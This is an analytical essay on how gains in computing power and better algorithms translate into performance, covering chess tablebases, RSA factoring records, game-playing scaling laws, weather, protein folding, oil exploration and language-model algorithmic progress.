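Each added piece multiplies the number of positions. An eighth piece can stand on any of 57 free squares and can be any of ten kinds (queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn, in either colour), so there are 570 ways to add it. The order in which the six pieces other than the kings are added makes no difference, so the total grows by a factor of 570/6, or 95. The same calculation gives about 148 for the sixth piece and 116 for the seventh. It ignores details such as the squares where pawns can't stand, but it agrees well with the growth in size of the Syzygy tables, a widely used set. They take up about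 1 gigabyte for up to five pieces, 150 gigabytes for six and 17 terabytes for seven.

Programmers had finished the six-piece tables by 2005, and the Moscow team finished the seven-piece ones in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a free version, the Syzygy set, in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The step from six to seven was quick because the Moscow team had a supercomputer. At one doubling every two years, a 95-fold increase in computing power takes about 13 years.

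According to an estimate quoted in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progress*, the eight-piece tables would be 100 times the size of the seven-piece ones and require 10,000 terabytes of disk space and 50 terabytes of memory. Better programming has since made the work much more practical. The program described in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* builds the tables one at a time and keeps most of the data on disk, so its developer expects 128 gigabytes of memory to be enough for even the largest. The largest finished files will probably still take about 5 terabytes each.

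The chess site Lichess announced a partial eight-piece tablebase called op1 in February 2026, according to a participant in the thread *Tablebase suggestion*. Another participant said work on a nine-piece successor had begun. The largest complete set still covered seven pieces, fourteen years after the Moscow team reached that number.

### Factoring large numbers

Integer factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, also has a record of progress in exact units. RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, relies on factoring being hard. Researchers can test how hard it is on the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes.

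The obvious method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root of the number, N. Ten more digits then multiply the work by 100,000. The best known method for large numbers of no special form, the number field sieve, avoids most of this search. Its work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The table applies the formula to successive records. The formula is only a guide because it leaves out corrections that change with the size of the number.

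| Year | Digits | Bits | Estimated work relative to 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 155 | 512 | 1 |
| 2005 | 200 | 663 | 220 |
| 2009 | 232 | 768 | 6,100 |
| 2019 | 240 | 795 | 14,000 |
| 2020 | 250 | 829 | 37,000 |
| 2026 | 260 | 862 | 96,000 |

The work rose nearly 100,000-fold in 27 years, while the number of digits rose by 68 per cent. A power law through the first and last records would have an exponent of about 0.045, within the range that Thompson and colleagues found in their five fields. But the work needed for extra digits rises more slowly than it would under strictly logarithmic returns. A tenfold increase in work added about 19 digits between the first two records and about 24 between the last two. The work rises more steeply for much smaller numbers. On one desktop processor, Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 100-digit number in 1.5 hours and a 110-digit number in 13.7 hours, about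 nine times as long. By the formula, going from 250 to 260 digits multiplies the work by only 2.6.

The 2009 record took less than 2,000 core years (a core year is one processor core running for a year). ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, which announced the result, projected from earlier records that 1,024-bit numbers would be similarly vulnerable within a decade. Seventeen years later, the public record is still 162 bits short of 1,024.

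The delay came from slower growth in the input, the computing effort people put into setting records, rather than from a steeper difficulty curve. By the formula, going from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work by about 1,200, much less than the 6,100-fold increase over the decade before. The total would be up to 2.4 million core years on 2009 hardware. The record is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability, because it includes only what people chose to attempt and publish.

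According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the same team set the 240-digit record in December 2019 and the 250-digit record a few months later. Eric Lu set the current record on 3 September 2026 by factoring the 260-digit number RSA-260 (Gudipati, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026). Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of this size is about as secure as a 74-bit key in a symmetric cipher, where an attacker has to search through the possible keys. Current practice is to use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. By the formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

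Numbers of a special form are easier to factor and have a separate record. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 320-digit example from 2012, so a forecaster who mixed the two categories would wrongly see a decline in the size of the numbers factored.

### Programs that learn to play

A program can also use computing power before the game starts. AlphaZero trains a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. A tree search improves on the network's suggestions, and the network learns from the improved moves. Training and search during play are then separate inputs.

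Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured both in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and a board that is easy to resize. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He rated the snapshots from matches of 1,024 games and set the rating of perfect play to zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes.

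Each model improved for a while and then levelled off. Taking the best result at each level of training, Jones found that a tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points, until the models reached perfect play. This is about twice the historical slope in chess. The odds of winning therefore grew slightly faster than the computing power, with an exponent of about 1.25, so doubling the computing power multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

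Jones describes the result more loosely, saying that a model with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games, which would be an exponent of exactly 1. He compares it to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. He suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each model drawing on a pool of strategies, but regards the resemblance as a coincidence until other games show the same pattern.

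Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by 7, and the training needed to play any better than random by 4. From 3×3 to 9×9, the training needed for perfect play rose about 118,000-fold. That is still far less than exhaustive search would suggest. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 alone adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either colour, so the number of possible arrangements rises by a factor of up to 3^17, or about 129 million. The models matched perfect play in their games without working through all of those positions.

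Jones fitted curves to results on small boards, and these curves predicted the results on larger ones. The prediction error fell exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. This is good evidence that a steep difficulty curve can be predictable, though it covers only one game and one family of models.

Training and play-time search could also replace each other. On the 9×9 board, a model with ten times as much training needed only about one fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of searching a single position. Jones had expected play-time search to need much less compute than training. He later thought the exchange made sense because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

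Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five tokens. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games, an agent's odds of winning grew as training compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The trend continued until the agents neared perfect play.

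Connect Four allows at most 7 moves at a turn, while Pentago allows up to 288. Under exhaustive search, a tenfold increase in computation would add almost three times as many plies in Connect Four as in Pentago, yet the exponents were the same. The branching factor therefore doesn't determine how strongly learned play responds to training. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why their exponent was less than half the 1.3 they calculated from Jones's data. They suggested that the cause might be the type of game or the network design, since Jones had increased both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width.

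*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that strength in a game without draws could in principle rise without limit against a fixed opponent. Hex has no draws, but on Jones's small boards the gap between random and perfect play was finite, and it grew by about 500 Elo points with each step in board size.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that larger networks played checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, better up to a point and then worse. Perfect play wasn't the limit, because Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at these positions but worse at the early ones that mattered more.

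*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a related limit in a self-taught chess program, whose strength levelled off at similar points whether it searched 64 or 400 times per move. More training might add tens of Elo points, but the program was roughly 400 points short of the upper estimate for Stockfish 13. Proposed remedies include a substantially larger network, more search during training and fresher games to learn from. In Jones's experiments, too, any single network eventually stopped improving, and the straight line came from moving to larger networks as computing power grew.

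## Measured returns in chess, Go, weather, protein folding and oil exploration

Researchers who train programs on small board games can decide how much computing power each program gets. For most technologies, forecasters have only historical records of how much computing people used and what they achieved with it. Thompson and colleagues assembled such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted the line

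performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

The chess data cover programs from Alex Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from a championship between programs. The input is the number of positions a program examines per second. Faster code also raises that number, and it falls when a program spends more computation on judging each position, as AlphaZero does.

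The Go record starts in 1990 because very little is known about the computing power of earlier programs. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones (free moves for the weaker player), and converted the ranks into Elo ratings.

For weather, the output is the average error in the maximum and minimum temperatures forecast by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The input is NOAA's total computing capacity.

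A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A recurring contest called CASP scores predicted shapes from 0 to 100 by their similarity to the measured ones. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest but could get computing power figures for only five programs. They had to estimate one of these, for DeepMind's AlphaFold 1, by multiplying another program's computation by four.

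The oil record covers BP's exploratory offshore wells, and the output is the share that did not turn out dry.

| Field | Output | Observations | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 24 | 0.49 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error in °F | 22 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
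| Protein folding | Score out of 100 | 5 | +6.7 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| BP's oil wells | Success rate, with a time trend removed | 33 | +43 percentage points | 3 | 0.85 |

The standard errors show how precisely the data determine each slope. For protein folding, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase, because there are only five observations.

R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. MIT News' *Q&A* with Neil Thompson describes the results as showing that computing power explains between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvements in these fields. But R² does not measure how much of the improvement computing power caused. In Go, ratings typically lie about 400 Elo points from the line, which is the difference the line predicts from a 40-fold change in computing power. That scatter lowers R² even if more computing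 power caused most of the long-run rise in ratings.

### Checking the slopes against the trends

Multiplying each slope by the yearly growth in the logarithm of computing power gives a predicted yearly improvement. Chess programs used 38 per cent more computing power each year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, the predicted gain is 34 points a year, close to the actual 37.6.

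| Field | Growth in computing per year | Predicted improvement per year | Actual improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 34 Elo | 37.6 Elo |
| Go | 95% | 71 Elo | 84 Elo |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 51% | 0.059°F | 0.062°F |

The actual figure for weather is based on the average error, which fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The comparison for Go is rougher because its actual figure goes back to the 1970s, while the growth in computing is measured from 1990.

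This agreement shows that the figures are consistent, but it is only weak evidence about cause. If performance and the logarithm of computing power both rise in nearly straight lines over time, the fitted slope will be close to the ratio of their yearly increases, whatever caused those increases. Suppose that hardware contributed only half of the yearly gain in chess and steadily improving algorithms contributed the rest. A tenfold increase in computing power would then add about 134 Elo points, but a regression that left out algorithms would still estimate the gain at up to 269.

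Several of the study's totals don't match its annual rates. It reports that computing power in Go has doubled every year since 1990 and has grown about a hundred billion-fold, but thirty years of doubling gives only about a billion-fold increase. A later figure of 390 million does fit. For chess, the study gives both 100 million and 140, and only the larger figure is compatible with six decades of growth at 38 per cent a year. The "nearly a trillion-fold" rise in computing power at NOAA between 1956 and 2017 is about ten times what growth of 51 per cent a year would produce. The annual rates are safer to use because they come from regressions that Thompson and colleagues report in full.

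### Why are the slopes for chess and Go so similar?

An exhaustive search gains less depth from extra computing power in Go than in chess, yet the fitted slopes differ by only 4 Elo points. They are probably this close partly by chance. Given the standard errors, the true slope for Go could be anywhere from about 50 points lower than the one for chess to 60 points higher.

The chess and Go measurements also use different units. The input is positions per second in chess and arithmetic operations per second in Go. The Go ratings are based on ranks, each worth roughly one free move at the start of the game, so a Go rating point may not represent the same improvement in results as a chess rating point.

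Go programs also stopped relying on near-exhaustive search. From 2006, many used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations and concentrates on the moves that do well. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added neural networks. Programs adopted these methods while computing power was growing, so the fitted slope for Go probably includes some of their effect.

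Go's larger number of moves may affect how much computing power a program needs to reach a given standard more than how much it gains from each further tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At 246 Elo points per tenfold increase, a 7,500-fold difference is worth about 950 points. The comparison is rough because the two machines used different methods and the number of processors in AlphaGo is an estimate.

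Neumann and Gros found equal slopes for Connect Four and Pentago, which gives some support to the idea that branching has little effect on the slope. But Jones found a much steeper slope for Hex, so 240 Elo points per tenfold increase is not a general rule for board games.

### What a finer weather grid costs

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box change over time. Smaller boxes can represent smaller weather systems, but according to Thompson and colleagues, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight (2³) times the computation.

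Neumann, Düben and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the scales in numerical weather and climate predictions* that smaller boxes also require shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. Doubling only the horizontal resolution therefore takes about eight times the computation, because there are four times as many boxes and twice as many steps. Doubling the vertical resolution as well raises the factor to 16, the upper figure in *Machine Learning Emulation of Gravity Wave Drag in Numerical Weather Forecasting*.

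Doubling a weather model's resolution takes eight times the computing power, so resolution grows as the cube root of computing power. This agrees with the estimate by Neumann and colleagues that refining global models from 500 to 5 kilometres took roughly a million times the computing power. A thousandfold increase in computing power makes the grid ten times finer, but by the fitted slope it reduces the error in a three-day temperature forecast by only 1°F. Exponential growth in computing power can therefore bring exponential growth in resolution but only linear improvement in forecast accuracy.

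Forecasters use computing power for more than finer grids. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which would take about 13,000 times the computation at a factor of eight per doubling of resolution. Forecasters also run the same model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences can grow into large ones. These extra runs can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100. Together, the two changes would take roughly 600,000 to 1.3 million times the computation. At NOAA's growth rate, computing power would have risen about 4.5 million-fold over the same 37 years, leaving a factor of three to seven for everything else, including more detailed physics.

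The past slope may not hold for much finer grids. Neumann and colleagues write that moving from 500 to 5 kilometres did not let modellers drop any of their approximations for processes too small for the grid. They expected a grid of about 1 kilometre to represent the largest storm clouds directly, making some of those approximations unnecessary. If they are right, some forecasts could improve faster than a line fitted to coarser models would suggest.

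Larger computers would only partly make up for the extra computation that a finer weather forecast needs. By one estimate, refining a weather model's grid from 5 to 1 kilometre multiplies the computation by 25 for the horizontal grid, 2 for more vertical levels and 5 for shorter time steps, or 250 in total. More processors could handle the extra grid boxes in parallel, but the time steps have to be computed in order. Even with fifty times as many processors, the forecast would take about five times as long, which is a serious limitation because operational forecasts have to finish within about an hour.

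### Oil exploration and rising difficulty

Oil companies study underground rock by sending seismic waves into it and recording the reflections. They map the rock from these recordings by solving a series of wave equations. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to do this for complex models, so companies worked with sets of two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional models became practical by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70 per cent for wells drilled with three-dimensional methods and 30 to 35 per cent for those drilled without them.

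BP's computing power grew from about 100 gigaflops (billions of operations per second) in 1999 to 20 million gigaflops in 2020. But the easiest places to drill had already been drilled. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year at any given level of computing power, while each tenfold increase in computing power raised it by 43 points.

Rising difficulty can cancel the benefit of a growing input. BP's computing power grew about 70 per cent a year, or 0.23 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. By these figures, that growth would raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points a year, but harder wells would lower it by 14, so the rate would still fall by 4 points a year. To keep the rate steady, BP would have had to more than double its computing power every year.

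The estimates are probably too large to describe the whole period. A net loss of 4 percentage points a year would total about 80 points over two decades, so nearly every well would have had to succeed at the start. The success rate for drilling in the United States as a whole rose from about 10 per cent in the 1940s to 70 per cent in the 2010s.

One likely reason is that BP's computing power grew exponentially at a steady rate, with an R² of 0.94 against the calendar year. This makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of time. A regression can then overstate both the gain from computing and the loss over time, because the two errors largely cancel.

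The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from one company. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, but excluded ExxonMobil and Total, which had too few data points. They excluded Chevron because they distrusted its data, which contained an unexplained collapse in 1992 and frequent jumps between success rates of 0 and 100 per cent. These are reasonable grounds for exclusion, but BP's 43-point slope can't represent the whole industry. The R² of 0.85 also applies only to the variation left after removing the time trend.

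### Logarithmic returns or a power law?

Thompson and colleagues got their exponents of 0.02 to 0.11 by fitting power laws to the same records. The power laws fit about as well as the logarithmic curves.

| Field | R², logarithmic returns | R², power law |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Go | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Protein folding | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| BP's oil wells | 0.85 | 0.78 |

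The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because one measures the fit to performance and the other the fit to its logarithm, but neither curve is clearly better across the five fields. For protein folding, the two fitted curves differ by only about one point over the range of the data, while the scores typically lie about six points from the line. With that much scatter, five observations are too few to tell which curve is right.

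The study's 2022 abstract contrasts its finding, that exponential growth in computing power brings linear gains, with the power law that economists usually assume. But in a January 2023 summary, Thompson and colleagues describe the same finding as "in line with economic theory".

The choice between a logarithmic line and a power law matters more for extrapolation, especially where the output has a limit. A protein score can't exceed 100, but the logarithmic line would rise from 90 to 100 with about 30 times the computing power and then keep rising. The success rate for oil wells can't exceed 100 per cent either, yet some of BP's rates do once the time trend is removed. For three-day weather forecasts, the logarithmic line would reach zero error after about nine more tenfold increases in computing power from the 2017 level, while the power law would still leave an error of about 1.4°F.

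### Does more computing power cause the improvement?

Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on tests by engineers in each field. For example, if NOAA has an hour to produce a forecast, it can run an experimental version for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. If it does, NOAA can use the test to justify buying a computer that finishes the same calculation in one hour.

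They also argue that more computing power probably brought some benefit, because owners of these systems bought far more of it than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because the cost of the machines fell once Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov.

Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power helps, but much weaker evidence for the size of the slopes, because a buyer only needs to know that the benefit justifies the price.

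In an appendix to the study, Thompson and colleagues run a stricter statistical test. They compare changes from one observation to the next rather than levels, which removes a steady trend shared by both series. If computing power drives performance directly, unusually large increases in computing power should coincide with unusually large improvements in performance.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes | R² for changes |
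|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 93 Elo | 0.03 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 209 Elo | 0.24 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 0.33°F | 0.21°F | 0.37 |
| Five-day weather forecasts | 0.33°F | 0.10°F | 0.08 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 0.95 |
| BP's oil wells | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 0.18 |

The result for Go holds up best. The effect in chess falls by more than half and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. This estimate uses 82 changes, but the main chess regression has only 31 observations, so the two must use different samples. The slope for oil halves. The result for protein folding appears to hold up well, but it is based on only four changes.

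In the appendix's weather results, the effect is statistically significant for three-day forecasts but not for those four to seven days ahead. Only the three-day result supports Thompson's statement to MIT News that performance "really jumps" when NOAA installs a larger computer.

The test may underestimate the benefit, because it looks for an immediate effect and programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware. Measurement errors also matter more for small changes than for a trend over several decades. The smaller estimates therefore leave the size of the effect uncertain, but don't refute the original slopes.

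The historical slope in chess, 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, is about 73 points per doubling. Direct experiments, which avoid the problem of shared trends, found that engines playing against themselves gained between 15 and 124 points from doubled thinking time. The historical slope is therefore plausible for an engine of middling strength but too high for the strongest.

The protein experiment found a much smaller gain than the historical record shows. The group behind Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers to predict protein structures, had its program generate more candidate structures for each protein. The appendix describes gains of 3 to 8 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation, but the coefficients in its table are 0.003 to 0.008, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the type used in the main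 analysis, the gain was 0.3 points, less than a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the historical record.

Extra computing power can be used to run redesigned algorithms as well as to generate more candidates with the same program. Thompson told MIT News that people can't just run an old program on a faster computer, but must constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more computing power. The historical slopes include the benefit of that redesign, so the slope for protein folding would probably be much too optimistic for a forecast in which hardware improves but the methods stay the same.

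## Better algorithms: how the difficulty curve itself moves

A better algorithm moves the difficulty curve by lowering the computing power needed for a given result. Some new algorithms reduce the computing power needed for every level of output by the same factor, so progress jumps once and then continues at its old pace. Others reduce how quickly the required computing power rises with output, so every later increase in computing power produces more progress than it would have before.

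### Lowering the curve or flattening it

When returns are logarithmic, reaching quality q takes computing power C = a·e^(kq). Constant-factor progress divides a by some number m. This raises quality once, by (ln m)/k, after which quality grows by g/k units a year as before, where g is the growth rate of computing power. Slope-changing progress reduces k, which increases the yearly gain. On a power-law curve, C = b·q^n, constant-factor progress lowers b and slope-changing progress lowers n.

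Suppose each further step of quality takes ten times the computing power, so reaching quality q takes C = 10^q. A constant-factor improvement that reaches the same quality with a hundredth of the computing power needs 10^q/100. A slope-changing algorithm needs ten times the computing power only for every two steps, but has a tenfold overhead, so it needs 10 × 10^(q/2).

| Quality | Original algorithm | Constant-factor improvement | Slope-changing improvement |
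|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 million | 1 million |

A researcher who tested the slope-changing algorithm only at quality 2 would see no benefit, but at quality 10 it needs only 1/10,000 as much computing power as the original. If computing power grows tenfold a year, the slope-changing algorithm gains two quality steps a year, while the other two algorithms gain one.

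Repeated constant-factor improvements can still matter a great deal. If they shrink a exponentially at rate h, quality grows by (g + h)/k units a year, just as it would if computing power grew at rate g + h. Researchers often multiply computing power by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and call the product effective compute.

### Chess, Go and mathematical solvers

Michael Hippke, an astrophysicist, estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. To beat Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue needed purpose-built chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Better software could therefore have replaced a great deal of hardware. But Stockfish's developers chose its rules and settings by running huge numbers of test games on modern computers, so programmers in 1994 would have struggled to develop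 it, even though their computers could have run it.

How this progress changed the slope depends on whether output is measured in search depth or Elo points. Modern pruning greatly reduces the work that each extra ply adds, so newer programs gain more depth from extra computing power, but they gain fewer Elo points. In the self-play tests with doubled thinking time, Stockfish 14 gained far less Elo from each doubling than the much weaker Fruit 2.1.

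In Go, the switch to Monte Carlo tree search from 2006 made extra computing power more useful. Earlier programs relied heavily on hand-written rules for judging positions, and faster hardware couldn't correct a bad rule. The new programs judged positions by playing out continuations, so playing out more of them directly improved their judgement. MoGo beat a professional in 2008 with a nine-stone handicap, and Zen beat one in 2012 with four stones. Hardware contributed too, since MoGo ran on a supercomputer.

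Companies use linear programming to find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Robert Bixby, who developed a leading commercial solver, estimated that algorithms for linear programming became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while computers became 1,600 times faster. Thorsten Koch and colleagues later compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, linear programming algorithms 9 times faster and integer programming algorithms 50 times faster.

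These ratios are averages over test problems, so they don't show whether the gains grow with problem size. They can also leave out the most important gains, because nobody can measure the speedup on a problem that would have taken the older solver centuries.

### Worst-case and typical difficulty

A satisfiability solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet every condition in a formula. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. Yet engineers routinely use these solvers to check chip designs, using formulas that can have millions of variables. When a modern solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which choices caused the conflict and records a new condition that rules out every other combination containing them.

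The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. One encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons each have a hole to themselves, although there are only n holes. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but Armin Haken showed in 1985 that proving it takes exponentially many steps in the form of logic these solvers are based on. Worst-case difficulty, the work needed to solve the hardest problem of a given size, can be a poor guide to the problems people want to solve. Chip designs, for example, have a regular structure that a solver can exploit.

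*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed families of algorithms, each made up of all the known methods for one problem. It tracked how running time grows with the size of the problem, so it mainly measured slope-changing progress. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enough to transform how people could use them. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 per cent of the existing ones, but both numbers fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have reached their theoretical optimum, and the easiest improvements may have run out.

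The slowdown is good evidence against assuming that every steep difficulty curve will eventually flatten. It is weaker evidence about practical speed, because most of the progress in satisfiability solvers would not show up in a survey based on worst cases.

### Finding an answer without checking every possibility

A problem with exponentially many possible solutions doesn't always take exponentially many steps to solve. Sixty numbered cards have about 8 × 10^81 possible orders, but a computer can sort them with fewer than 300 comparisons because each comparison rules out a large share of the remaining orders. Exhaustive search is slow because one failure provides no information that would help avoid the next.

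Protein folding is a harder example. A protein may have 10^300 possible configurations, yet many proteins fold within seconds, so folding can't involve trying them all either. AlphaFold, DeepMind's structure predictor, compares the sequence of a protein's building blocks with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. The network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures.

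AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 87 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in the 2020 CASP contest, compared with about 60 for the first AlphaFold two years earlier. At the historical rate of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 27-point gain would take about 10,000 times as much computing power. DeepMind redesigned the network between the two contests, so the new method probably accounts for much of the gain.

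AlphaFold 2 needs little computation for each prediction, but a forecaster who counted only computation would miss the experiments that made this possible. DeepMind trained the program on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. The program also needs databases of related sequences, and it is usually less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

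Machine-learned weather models also depend on earlier work. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, whereas a conventional forecast takes a supercomputer. But GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had produced by combining past observations with a conventional physics-based model. Its training data therefore contain the results of a great deal of earlier simulation.

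GraphCast also needs a conventional estimate of the current weather to start each forecast. Its grid of about 28 kilometres is coarser than the centre's 9-kilometre grid, and training a version with a finer grid would require finer data. The cost of the whole forecasting system has fallen much less than the cost per forecast, which has dropped dramatically.

### Have language models changed slope?

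In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that algorithmic progress in language models has reduced the compute needed only by a constant factor, as part of a wider argument that performance responds poorly to computing power. He uses estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that each year training compute has grown about fourfold, while better algorithms have divided the compute needed by about three. He argues that if higher quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does, but with a smaller constant.

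This understates how much a constant can matter when it falls every year. By Ord's own figures, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, so under logarithmic returns, quality improves 1.8 times as fast as it would from growth in computing power alone. But his point about the slope is separate and testable.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed historical study, examined whether algorithms had changed the exponents that relate performance to model size and data. The fitted changes were so small that the main model omits them. This supports Ord, but only indirectly, because the study compared existing models that differed in many ways at once.

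Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models to compare the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence. They measured output as loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Some of this error is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times the compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times with the LSTM.

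The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies this advantage by about 1.9.

Refinements to the Transformer after 2017 fit Ord's description much better. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed several of them together, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text is another exception because its benefit also grows with scale.

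Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the estimated total gain over the LSTM is 3,360 times. The Transformer and the new rule for dividing compute account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives a total from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the curve still matches the small-scale experiments.

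The study may also have underestimated how much the gains depend on scale. It assigns a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites estimates of sevenfold and twentyfold gains that keep growing with compute. But filtering the training data may help small models more than large ones.

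Ord's claim therefore seems right for most individual refinements but not for the most important one. His wider pessimism is still partly justified, because even the Transformer needs 1,700 times as much compute to halve its avoidable loss.

If the largest gains depend on scale, better algorithms may also be a poor substitute for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model:

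capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and making the algorithms ten times better does not change that. Raising T to 100 instead increases capability to 10,000. The paper also suggests a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped.

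### Dividing the credit

Constant-factor progress is easy to separate from hardware progress because it adds the same number of steps at any budget. Slope-changing progress is harder to separate because it adds more steps at larger budgets. Suppose a field moves from the original algorithm in the earlier table to the slope-changing one while its computing budget rises from 10,000 to 100 million. Quality rises from 4 to 14. If hardware improves first, it adds four steps and the algorithm then adds six. If the algorithm improves first, it adds two steps and hardware then adds eight. Four of the ten steps exist only because both improved, so no division of credit between them is uniquely correct.

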